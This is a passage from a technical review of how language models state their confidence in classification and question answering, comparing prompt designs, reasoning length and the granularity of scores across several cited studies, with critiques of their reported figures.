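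Wang and colleagues conclude that methods that use a second call are less sensitive to the number of right answers, because checking an answer doesn't require choosing among alternatives. This is broadly true of their 15 methods, many of which use token probabilities or repeated samples, but it doesn't hold well for the two verbalised methods. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, Llama's accuracy rose to 62%. Its confidence fell by 9 points, to 54%, with separate prompting, but fell by less than 3 points and stayed above 92% with joint prompting. Adding questions with several right answers lowered each verbalised method's AUROC by 0.026.

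The cause of the fall in average confidence from 95% to 64% is uncertain. The paper gives one accuracy per model instead of one per prompt, so it is unclear whether both confidence scores refer to the same answers, though different answers could hardly explain so large a fall. The joint prompt also describes the model as a knowledgeable assistant, while the separate prompt describes it as a calibrated evaluator. This change of role may encourage lower numbers and explain part of the fall.

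The separate prompt here is a form of self-probing and uses a fresh session, whereas the two-stage prompt that did badly on GPT-3.5 continued the same conversation. The fresh session may help, which would also fit the advantage of self-probing on GPT-4. But these studies used different models and questions, and none compared a second turn with a fresh session under otherwise equal conditions.

### Does solving a problem distort the confidence?

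Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a reason to keep the two requests separate. They searched the activations of three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for directions that correspond to confidence and to accuracy.

To find the confidence direction, they averaged the activations for cases with high stated confidence and subtracted the average for cases with low stated confidence. For the accuracy direction, they took the same kind of difference between high-accuracy and low-accuracy cases. They then compared the two directions, a and b, by cosine similarity:

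cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

A similarity of 1 means that the directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no instruction training, the similarity reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. A negative value means that the activations linked to high confidence resemble those linked to wrong answers.

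Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". In their account, solving a problem disrupts the model's estimate of how likely it is to succeed. They suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of engagement, and so becomes more confident on problems it finds hard.

Their method doesn't support this explanation. The joint prompt printed in the paper asks for the confidence before the solution. The researchers also state that they always used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have affected the activations.

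The prompts also end differently. The confidence-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the model writes the number next. The joint prompt ends with an instruction about the format of the final answer. The activations therefore come from different points in the task, and this alone might change how the directions relate to each other.

The network may still begin to prepare a solution while it processes the prompt, and the upcoming solution may change how it represents confidence. One could test this weaker claim by keeping the prompt the same, placing the confidence before the solution in one condition and after it in the other, and reading the activations just before the confidence number.

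The study also doesn't show that joint prompting made the stated confidence worse, because it gives neither an ECE nor an AUROC for joint confidence. When the researchers altered the model's activations to change the confidence it stated during a joint reply, the model solved fewer problems correctly. This suggests that solving a problem and stating confidence share some activations, but a user who writes a prompt doesn't alter activations this way.

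The paper's results on Qwen's activations are stronger. When the prompt asked only for an answer, a linear formula applied to these activations predicted how often Qwen would get each question right, with a correlation of 0.80. The direction in that formula was almost at right angles to the one that best predicted stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. The activations seem to contain information about Qwen's accuracy that the model doesn't use when it states its confidence.

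The researchers used the formula to set a target confidence for each mathematics problem, then adjusted the model's activations to bring the stated confidence closer to the target. This lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The method needs access to the activations, so someone who sees only text can't use it. Its confidence call also contains no answer, so the stated confidence can't depend on a particular label.

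### Design or wording?

Switching from joint to separate prompting also changes the wording of the prompt. If rewording either prompt would change the result just as much, a difference between joint and separate confidence is weak evidence that the design matters.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose a way to measure the effect of rewording. They give a model several prompts with the same meaning and keep those that lead to an equivalent answer. They then calculate how much the confidence varies:

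robustness = 1 − average, over questions, of the standard deviation of confidence across prompts

They applied this to ten methods, including verbalised confidence, on 11 models and four sets of open-ended questions. Most methods scored high on robustness, but a method can score high even when a change in wording shifts its results enough to affect a comparison of designs.

Robustness can stay high even when a change of wording shifts the ECE. Suppose a model gives every film review a confidence of 0.95 under one wording and 0.85 under another. The standard deviation for each review is 0.05, so robustness is 0.95, but average confidence has moved by 0.10 and the ECE can move by the same amount. In general, if confidence differs by d between two wordings on every item, robustness is 1 − d ÷ 2. A shift of 0.05 is twice the largest difference between joint and two-stage ECE on the disaster tweets,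 but it would still leave robustness at 0.975.

Xiong and colleagues ran a small direct test of wording, using a joint prompt that also asked for reasoning. When the prompt began with "You are a confident GPT", the ECE was 0.274 and the AUROC was 0.568. When it began with "You are a cautious GPT", they were 0.281 and 0.595. The AUROC difference of 0.027 is larger than the difference of 0.021 between joint and separate confidence for Qwen 2.5 14B on questions with one right answer. The differences for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.109) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.081) are several times larger, so they are harder to attribute to wording.

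Instructions about caution can have much larger effects. To collect a wide range of confidence scores, Miao and Ungar added notes to their confidence-only prompt. With no note, they expected values of 95 to 100% from Qwen 2.5 7B, based on a pilot study. With a note telling the model to assume that it was probably wrong, they expected 10 to 20%. Such notes are meant to change the answer, so they aren't rewordings in the sense of the robustness measure. But a separate prompt that describes the model as a careful or calibrated judge is somewhere between a neutral rewording and an instruction to lower the number.

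Testing several wordings of each design on the same labels could separate the effect of the design from the effect of the wording. Suppose three joint prompts have ECEs of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12, and three separate prompts have ECEs of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11. Separate prompting is better by 0.01 on average, but ECE varies by 0.06 within each design. A user would then gain more from choosing a good wording than from adding a call. The comparisons of joint and separate prompting above use only one wording of each, apart from small changes for different types of question.

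#### Whether the score depends on the label

Xia and colleagues found that most methods gave similar confidence to answers with different meanings, even though those answers could not all be right. This is a more serious weakness than lack of robustness. They used a simulation to show why the usual measures can miss it.

They gave each simulated question a chance of success p, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and generated right and wrong answers accordingly. One of their estimators stated exactly p for every answer to a question, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its ECE was close to zero, and its AUROC was 0.83. The AUROC can also be derived. Right answers are more common where p is high, with density 2p, and wrong answers where p is low, with density 2(1 − p). The probability that a random right answer has a higher p than a random wrong one is

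∫ from 0 to 1 of 2(1 − q) × (1 − q²) dq = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

A confidence score can have excellent calibration and discrimination without depending on the answer. In classification, a high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the score depends on the label the model chose, because the score may only reflect how hard each review is.

A user can check whether the confidence from a self-probing prompt depends on the proposed label by swapping the label. With two labels, the confidence in "negative" and the confidence in "positive" for the same review should add up to about 1. If the model gives 0.90 to "negative" and 0.10 to "positive", its score depends on the label. If it gives 0.90 and 0.85, the second call mostly returns high confidence for whatever label the prompt proposes and will do little to catch the classifier's mistakes.

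## What chain of thought does to the confidence

A model can write reasoning before it gives its label, before it gives its confidence, or both. Reasoning about the class concerns the text. For the review "too much of the humor falls flat", the model might write that "falls flat" is a criticism, but that "too much of" implies some of the jokes work. When the model then reasons about its confidence in that judgement, it might write that the sentence is short and offers little evidence for either label.

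### Where the reasoning can go

In a joint prompt, both kinds of reasoning can have their own field:

```
{"evidence": "...", "label": "...", "doubts": "...", "confidence": ...}
```

The text under "evidence" can affect both the label and the number. The text under "doubts" comes too late to change the label but can still lower the number. Leaving out the doubts and writing r for the reasoning about the class, the probability of the whole reply is

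P(r, y, c | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r) × P(c | x, r, y)

When a model reasons before stating its confidence, it can use any evidence that came up in the reasoning, which may make the confidence more accurate. But if the reasoning supports only one label, the stated confidence may be too high. For example, if "negative" has a 60% chance of being right for an ambivalent review, the ideal confidence in "negative" is still about 60%, even when all the reasoning supports that label.

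With separate prompts, the design determines whether the second call includes the first call's reasoning:

| Design | Reasoning about the class | Reasoning about the confidence | Is the class reasoning in the input when the model writes the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prompt | Before the label | Between label and number | Yes |
| Second turn | First reply | Second reply, before the number | Yes, if the conversation keeps it |
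| Self-probing | First session | Second session, before the number | No, unless the user copies it in |

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some interfaces drop this text from the conversation after each reply, so when the confidence is requested in a second turn, the context may contain the label without the reasoning behind it. Separate prompting with these models therefore requires checking whether the interface keeps the chain of thought.

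In self-probing the two kinds of reasoning overlap, because analysing a proposed label means thinking about the text again.

### Early results

Tian and colleagues also ran their two-stage prompt on GPT-3.5 with chain of thought in the first turn, which the model could still see in the second. The last row of the table adds its ECE, before and after temperature scaling, to those of the one-guess prompts without reasoning:

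| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, no reasoning | 0.068 → 0.076 | 0.234 → 0.084 | 0.389 → 0.256 |
| Two-stage, no reasoning | 0.131 → 0.099 | 0.340 → 0.203 | 0.431 → 0.245 |
| Two-stage, reasoning first | 0.110 → 0.123 | 0.323 → 0.246 | 0.419 → 0.259 |

Reasoning made the two-stage prompt slightly better before scaling and slightly worse after it. The joint prompt without reasoning beat the two-stage prompt both before and after scaling. Adding reasoning to a joint prompt, or placing it just before the confidence number, brought no consistent gain either. However, the example format asked for only a one-sentence explanation, so this tested only very short reasoning.

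Reasoning can improve calibration without making the confidence score useful. For example, Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It answered 93.6% of the problems correctly and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The ECE was therefore only 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, but a constant score can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

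The main case for reasoning comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The study compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two open factual and four multiple-choice. In a single reply, it reasoned about the answer, reasoned about its confidence, and chose one of ten confidence classes from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

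The researchers report that the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, but their full results contain a fourth exception, a slightly higher ECE for one model on mathematics. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures on all six sets, probably because of a copying error. The overall pattern doesn't depend on those rows. In a separate run where the classes had names but no numbers, switching Qwen3's thinking mode on cut its ECE on trivia questions from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778, while accuracy rose only from 0.717 to 0.742.

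The next table covers NonambigQA, a set of search queries that each have one clear answer. The first value in each cell is for the ordinary model and the second is for the reasoning model. Accuracy is from the ten-class run.

| Pair | Accuracy | Ten classes: ECE | AUROC | Plain number: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
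| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |

The reasoning models were less accurate here, so better answers can't explain their better scores. The calibration gain depended on the answer format. When the researchers asked for a plain number such as 0.95, as most classification prompts do, only one of the three pairs had a lower ECE with reasoning, but the gain in AUROC was larger with a plain number in all three. Adding reasoning to a prompt that asks for a number is therefore more likely to improve ranking than calibration.

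#### Which part of the reasoning matters

To find the source of the gain, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model answer again from the edited text. In one version, they cut the passage about confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed expressions of doubt, such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed every alternative and change of direction, which left a straight argument for the final answer.

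| Reasoning in the context | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.494 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of doubt | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.500 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
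| No reasoning at all | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.457 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy barely changes across the first four rows, so the differences come from the confidence. Considering alternatives contributed most, and reasoning about the confidence contributed little. Without the alternatives, the ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning. Removing them also shortens the reasoning and, at least in the published example, removes the expressions of doubt, so the edit doesn't isolate their effect. But AUROC rose when only the doubts were missing and fell when the alternatives were missing, so losing the alternatives must have had its own effect.

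The researchers also cut the reasoning off at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' scores generally improved as the reasoning went on. The ordinary models' scores mostly showed no trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning. Like the early results on GPT-3.5, this suggests that an ordinary step-by-step explanation may not improve a model's confidence estimates.

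Ordinary models can imitate the more useful kind of reasoning when the prompt includes examples of it. With three examples from R1-Distill-Qwen, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.084 under the main joint prompt to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.796. Qwen2.5 gained less, and its AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696.

#### Joint and two-turn prompts when both include reasoning

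Yoon and colleagues also split the task into two turns for the ordinary models. The model reasoned about the answer in the first turn, then reasoned about its confidence and stated it in the second. The table compares the AUROC of joint and separate prompting, with both kinds of reasoning in each.

| Model | TriviaQA: joint | Two turns | NonambigQA: joint | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.658 |
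| GLM-4 | 0.675 | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.573 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 0.749 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.650 | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.620 |

Confidence from the joint prompt ranked answers better for three of the four models on both sets. Asking in two turns lowered the ECE in only three of the eight cases, by at most 0.012. Accuracy differed by up to 0.044 between the designs, so the answers were not all the same. But the results give no reason to add a second turn when the first reply already contains reasoning.

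### More reasoning and a second reader

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the amount of reasoning in one of the same models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They used 270 open questions, about half of them mathematical and most of the rest factual. If the model stopped reasoning early, they appended "Wait," and had it continue. If it reached the token limit, they cut it off and asked for its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

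Without reasoning, accuracy was 41% and AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose to 63% and AUROC to 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. The paper calls this better calibration but reports AUROC, not ECE. At 63% accuracy, those averages imply an overall confidence of about 89%, so the ECE was still at least 0.26.

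Podolak and Verma then gave only the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, which listed the answers mentioned in the text and predicted which one the first model would choose. They scored the first model as more uncertain when this prediction was spread more evenly over the answers. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the first model's own confidence (0.851).

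They conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its uncertainty and must write out alternatives before it can state a reliable confidence. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the reasoning contains enough information to produce an equally good ranking. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they weren't the same signal. On factual questions, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 even without reasoning, and Kumaran and colleagues found a usable confidence signal in a model's activations just after a short answer. The instructions also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so the gain can't be attributed to reasoning about the answer alone.

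With separate prompting, a user could copy the classifier's reasoning into a fresh session and have a second, cheaper model judge how seriously the classifier considered the other labels. Self-probing normally omits this step. The second model would have little to assess if the reasoning treated the answer as already known and mentioned only one label.

### The case that longer reasoning harms

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) uses a classification task with fixed labels. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attach a confidence level to many of their statements. For each of 300 statements, models had to predict whether experts had assigned "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. Lacombe et al. varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

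Accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the early gain could be chance, but the later fall is less likely to be. The predicted levels were 6% too high on average without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. On a second task, classifying the strength of evidence that something causes cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason.

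The results show that longer reasoning can bias a classifier towards one end of an ordered scale. The title suggests that reasoning also made the model overconfident in its own answers, which the study didn't measure. "High confidence" was a class the model could choose, and the model never said how likely its choice was to be right. A film classifier could drift towards "very positive" in the same way, whether its confidence in its labels became more accurate, less accurate or didn't change.

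In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for its confidence in its own answer in a follow-up turn. The model answered 47 trick questions on topics such as counting and logic, three times under each of four instructions, which ranged from answering directly to trying several approaches and checking the work. Hiremath and Hiremath proposed that reasoning first improves calibration and then worsens it, because a model that starts with a wrong idea keeps adding text that supports it.

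In the table, the gap is average confidence minus accuracy. Adding the gap back to accuracy gives average confidence.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Gap | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| 2–3 sentences | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

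The ECE column can't be right if it covers the same responses as the other columns. ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the first value should be at least 0.493, not 0.044. The study gives little support for the claim of a rise and fall, because that claim depends on the ECE column.

Contrary to the title's claim, overconfidence roughly halved between no reasoning and the longest reasoning, because accuracy rose by 28 percentage points while confidence rose by only 3 and stayed close to 1 throughout. The theory assumes that the model's first idea determines whether its answer is right, which fits poorly with such a large rise in accuracy. Only 574 of the study's 1,368 responses, which include some from a larger model, were usable. If the model was more likely to leave out a number when it was unsure, the remaining responses overstate its confidence.

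### How far the results conflict

Considering accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately resolves most of the apparent conflict. The table shows how each changed after adding reasoning or replacing an ordinary model with a reasoning model.

| Comparison | Accuracy | ECE or gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen for Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 0.560 → 0.646 | 0.230 → 0.039 | 0.636 → 0.654 |
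| GLM-Z1 for GLM-4, multiple choice | 0.637 → 0.669 | 0.250 → 0.124 | 0.626 → 0.648 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, factual questions, 0 to 200 tokens | 0.51 → 0.53 | not given | 0.66 → 0.84 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, mathematics, 0 to 200 tokens | 0.27 → 0.56 | not given | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trick questions, none to longest | 0.461 → 0.739 | 0.493 → 0.245 | not given |

The multiple-choice questions come from the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge. In the first row, accuracy rose by 0.086 and ECE fell by 0.191, so more than half of the fall in ECE probably came from lower confidence. AUROC rose by only 0.018. In the third row, discrimination improved greatly with almost no change in accuracy. In the last row, the rise in accuracy explains the whole improvement.

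The evidence that reasoning improves discrimination is therefore strong for open factual questions and weaker for questions with fixed options, which are closer to classification. On difficult multiple-choice questions, CALIBER's larger model did separate right answers from wrong ones much better after reasoning, but that model had special training. Miao and Ungar's "reasoning contamination" is not evidence that reasoning does harm, because they measured activations before the model had written any reasoning.

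Findings conflict on how long the reasoning should be. Podolak and Verma found that the ranking on mathematics kept improving up to about 3,500 tokens. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain when they forced reasoning models to continue past their natural end, and Lacombe and colleagues found their worst labels at a medium budget. These studies used different tasks and different ways to lengthen the reasoning, so their results don't show which budget would suit film reviews. A user would have to try a few budgets on labelled examples.

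Much overconfidence also remains after reasoning. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on four sets of factual questions. The ECE of its stated confidence ranged from 0.178 on TriviaQA, where 73% of its answers were right, to 0.661 on SimpleQA, where only 7% were. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was fairly good, at 0.825. They also trained a linear formula to predict correctness from the model's activations between the reasoning and the answer. The formula's ECE was 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.075 on SimpleQA, so the activations contained much better information about correctness than the stated confidence did.

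That formula's scores mostly reflected which questions the model could answer. They separated right from wrong answers to the same question only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.650. The scores in the reasoning studies may have the same limitation, particularly in Podolak and Verma's set, which mixes school arithmetic with competition mathematics. A high AUROC there could come largely from separating easy questions from hard ones.

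### Reflecting on every label in one call

Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, tested reasoning on classification with a single call. Their main task was to grade a chatbot's replies on qualities such as coherence. For each possible grade, the prompt asks the model to:

1. give initial feedback on whether the grade is correct
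2. look for errors in that reasoning
3. give final feedback
4. state a probability from 0 to 1 that the grade is correct

This joint prompt makes the model consider every alternative, because the model has to give a score for every class and reason before each one. The program then takes the grade with the highest probability.

A final step adjusts the score of the chosen grade. It uses the fact that grades have an order, so that a mistake between 4 and 5 is smaller than one between 1 and 5. With C_i for the score of grade i and d_i for its distance from the chosen grade,

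adjusted confidence = [sum over i of C_i ÷ (1 + d_i)] ÷ [sum over i of C_i]

The table gives results on a private collection of 314 conversations that people had graded on eight qualities. The researchers used Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B, both now old, but don't state which one produced these figures.

| Method | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for every grade | 0.138 | 0.169 | 0.591 |
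| With reflection | 0.256 | 0.301 | 0.697 |
| With reflection and adjustment | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.740 |

Reflection clearly improved the ranking (AUROC) but worsened calibration. The paper does not report accuracy for either prompt, so some of the gain in AUROC could come from a change in the predicted labels.

When the scores sum to 1, the adjustment can only raise the confidence, although Bodhwani and colleagues describe it as a remedy for overconfidence. Suppose the scores for five labels from "very negative" to "very positive" are 0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. The confidence in "negative" then rises from 0.50 to 0.73. With two labels, the adjusted confidence is always at least 0.75. If the model's scores summed to about 1, the improvement in ECE suggests that reflection had made the model underconfident. The adjustment can lower the confidence when the scores sum to more than 1, but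 the paper doesn't report the sums. The formula also makes no sense for labels without an order, such as topics. Temperature scaling on labelled examples would be a safer correction, since it can move confidence in either direction.

The researchers also tried reflection on 13,600 factual statements, half of them true, with the model rating how likely each one was to be correct. The area under the precision–recall curve, which would be about 0.5 by chance here, rose from 0.700 with a plain request for confidence to 0.890 with reflection. That is close to the 0.910 achieved by a method trained on the model's activations.

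Even a single call takes many output tokens when there are many labels, because the model writes feedback on each one. If the feedback takes 50 tokens per label, a task with 60 labels needs about 3,000 output tokens for every text.

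## How many distinct confidence values models use

A prompt that asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 allows 101 different replies, but models use only some of them, and use a few far more often than the rest. The simplest way to measure this is to count the distinct confidence values a model gives across a dataset. The count is two for the ten film reviews in the first section, where eight have a confidence of 0.95 and two have 0.60.

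### What the count leaves out

The count tends to grow with the number of items. If a model gives some value to a share p of all items, the chance that this value appears at least once among n items is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Counts of distinct confidence values are hard to compare across datasets of different sizes, because rare values are more likely to appear in larger datasets. A value that the model gives to one review in 500 has an 18% chance of appearing among 100 reviews and an 86% chance among 1,000. Sun and colleagues, for example, found 1 to 13 confidence levels on two-class tasks, but their test sets had at most 300 items.

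The count also depends on rounding and on whether one counts confidence values or class probabilities. Whole percentages need no rounding, but averages of several replies do, since 0.9333 and 0.9334 are two values at four decimal places but one at two. Converting confidence to P(positive) can raise the count, because a "positive" and a "negative" answer, both given with 0.95 confidence, become 0.95 and 0.05. For GPT-4o mini on a task about pairs of sentences, Sun and colleagues found four distinct class probabilities but only two confidence levels.

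The most serious weakness is that the count ignores how often the model uses each value. Suppose three models each use four values on 80 reviews:

| Model | Reviews at each value | Distinct values | Share of commonest value | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 4 | 25% | 2.00 |
| B | 40, 20, 10, 10 | 4 | 50% | 1.75 |
| C | 77, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 96% | 0.29 |

The share of the commonest value, or of the three commonest, shows the difference at once. Shannon entropy uses the whole distribution. With p for the share of items at each value,

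H = − sum over values of p × log₂(p)

For model B, H is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common values that would have the same entropy, which is 4 for model A, 3.4 for B and 1.2 for C. Entropies from two papers are comparable only when they are in the same units and use the same grouping. Sun and colleagues sort confidence into 20 bins and use natural logarithms, so their maximum entropy is about 3.0.

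Entropy ignores the distance between values. Replies split evenly between 94 and 95 have an entropy of 1 bit, and so do replies split evenly between 5 and 95. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, therefore report the variance of the confidence scores alongside the count. Their reason comes from a way of splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

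The calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, so it is high when some levels are much more accurate than others. For the ten film reviews, the three parts are 0.0065, 0.0225 and 0.16, which give the Brier score of 0.144 calculated earlier. If confidence is perfectly calibrated, its variance equals the resolution. Without calibration, variance is a poor measure of resolution, because a model that chose between 0.60 and 0.95 at random could have a high variance and no resolution.

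### Round numbers

Xiong and colleagues published histograms of the confidence four models stated on five datasets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The values were typically multiples of five, and most lay between 80 and 100%, a range that contains only five such multiples: 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100.

Those models are now very old, but the pattern has lasted. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The stated percentages still seemed to favour multiples of five, such as 25, 50 and 75. They give no count, but their examples suggest that models use round numbers even when their stated confidence is not high.

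*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) found still coarser scores in translation. Two open models rated each word of translations from English into five languages, giving a number from 0 to 1. Each word had its own prompt, separate from the one that produced the translation. A second version rated each token instead of each word.

Every score was a multiple of 0.1, so the models used at most 11 values. The table shows how many scores fell on coarser steps:

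| Model and unit | Exactly 0 or 1 | Multiple of 0.2 | Multiple of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23, words | 15.9% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Aya 23, tokens | 54.2% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, words | 2.8% | 49.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, tokens | 2.7% | 47.1% | 100% |

Aya 23 in effect used a six-step scale. Its numbers therefore offered almost no more detail than the six verbal labels that Marashian and colleagues also tried, which ranged from "very uncertain" to "very certain".

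### Six models on a scale from 0 to 100

The most detailed measurements come from *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which tested six models on 1,000 four-option questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Under a joint prompt, each model gave its answer first and then rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). None of these tasks is classification with a fixed set of labels, although MMLU and TruthfulQA list the possible answers.

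| Model | Commonest value | Accuracy at that value | Share of three commonest | Distinct values | Entropy (bits) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85% | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
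| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 0.74 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the models used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. On single datasets, the counts ranged from 13 (Qwen3-30B on mathematics) to 30 (Llama 4 Maverick on MMLU). A count over all the questions together would be higher, since GPT-5.2 alone used 23 values on MMLU.

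Most of these values were rare. Gemini's three most common values covered 92.1% of its replies to 1,000 questions, and the other 14 averaged fewer than six replies each. The count of 17 therefore makes Gemini's confidence look much more varied than it was.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. On MMLU, Gemini gave a confidence of 100 for 66.1% of questions, and its three most common values covered 91.5%. Entropy would be lowest if the other 25.4% in the top three all fell on one value and the remaining 8.5% on another. That would give 1.20 bits, but the paper reports 0.98. The reported entropies for both Qwen models on MMLU are also lower than the shares of their most common values allow.

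The accuracy on mathematics is also surprisingly low. GPT-5.2 got 78% of the GSM8K problems right, whereas the much older GPT-4 got 93.6% in Xiong and colleagues' tests. An error in reading or marking the answers could explain this. Such an error would not change the counts of distinct confidence values, but it would distort the AUROC, the ECE and every other measure that depends on which answers were right.

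### Other scales

Dai and Wang then changed only the scale in the prompt. In one experiment they raised its lower end from 0 to 20, 40 or 60. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model that is 50% confident should write 80. But the replies crowded closer to the top of the scale. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered 12.4% of the scale from 0 to 100, or about 12 points, and 7.2% of the scale from 60 to 100, or about 3 points.

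Another experiment used scales with irregular endpoints, such as 3 to 38. Only seven of the 36 whole numbers on that scale (19%) are multiples of five, yet multiples of five made up 58 to 68% of the replies, depending on the model. Between 9 and 21% of replies fell outside the scale.

Using a scale from 0 to 97 made little difference, and multiples of five still made up 85 to 94% of replies. Dai and Wang report that at most 1.2% of replies fell outside this scale, but they counted only replies that missed by more than 5% of its width, or 4.85 points. A reply of 100 is only 3 points over, so the figure doesn't include models that answered 100.

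The paper also tests scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10, 0 to 20 and 0 to 50. The scale from 0 to 20 produced more varied replies than the one from 0 to 100. On MMLU, the share of multiples of five fell from 94.2% to 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 88.7% to 57.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. The reported entropy rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits and from 1.95 to 3.02 bits, respectively. The paper doesn't give the number of distinct values used on the 0 to 20 scale, but it can't exceed 21.

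### Whether 0 to 20 works better

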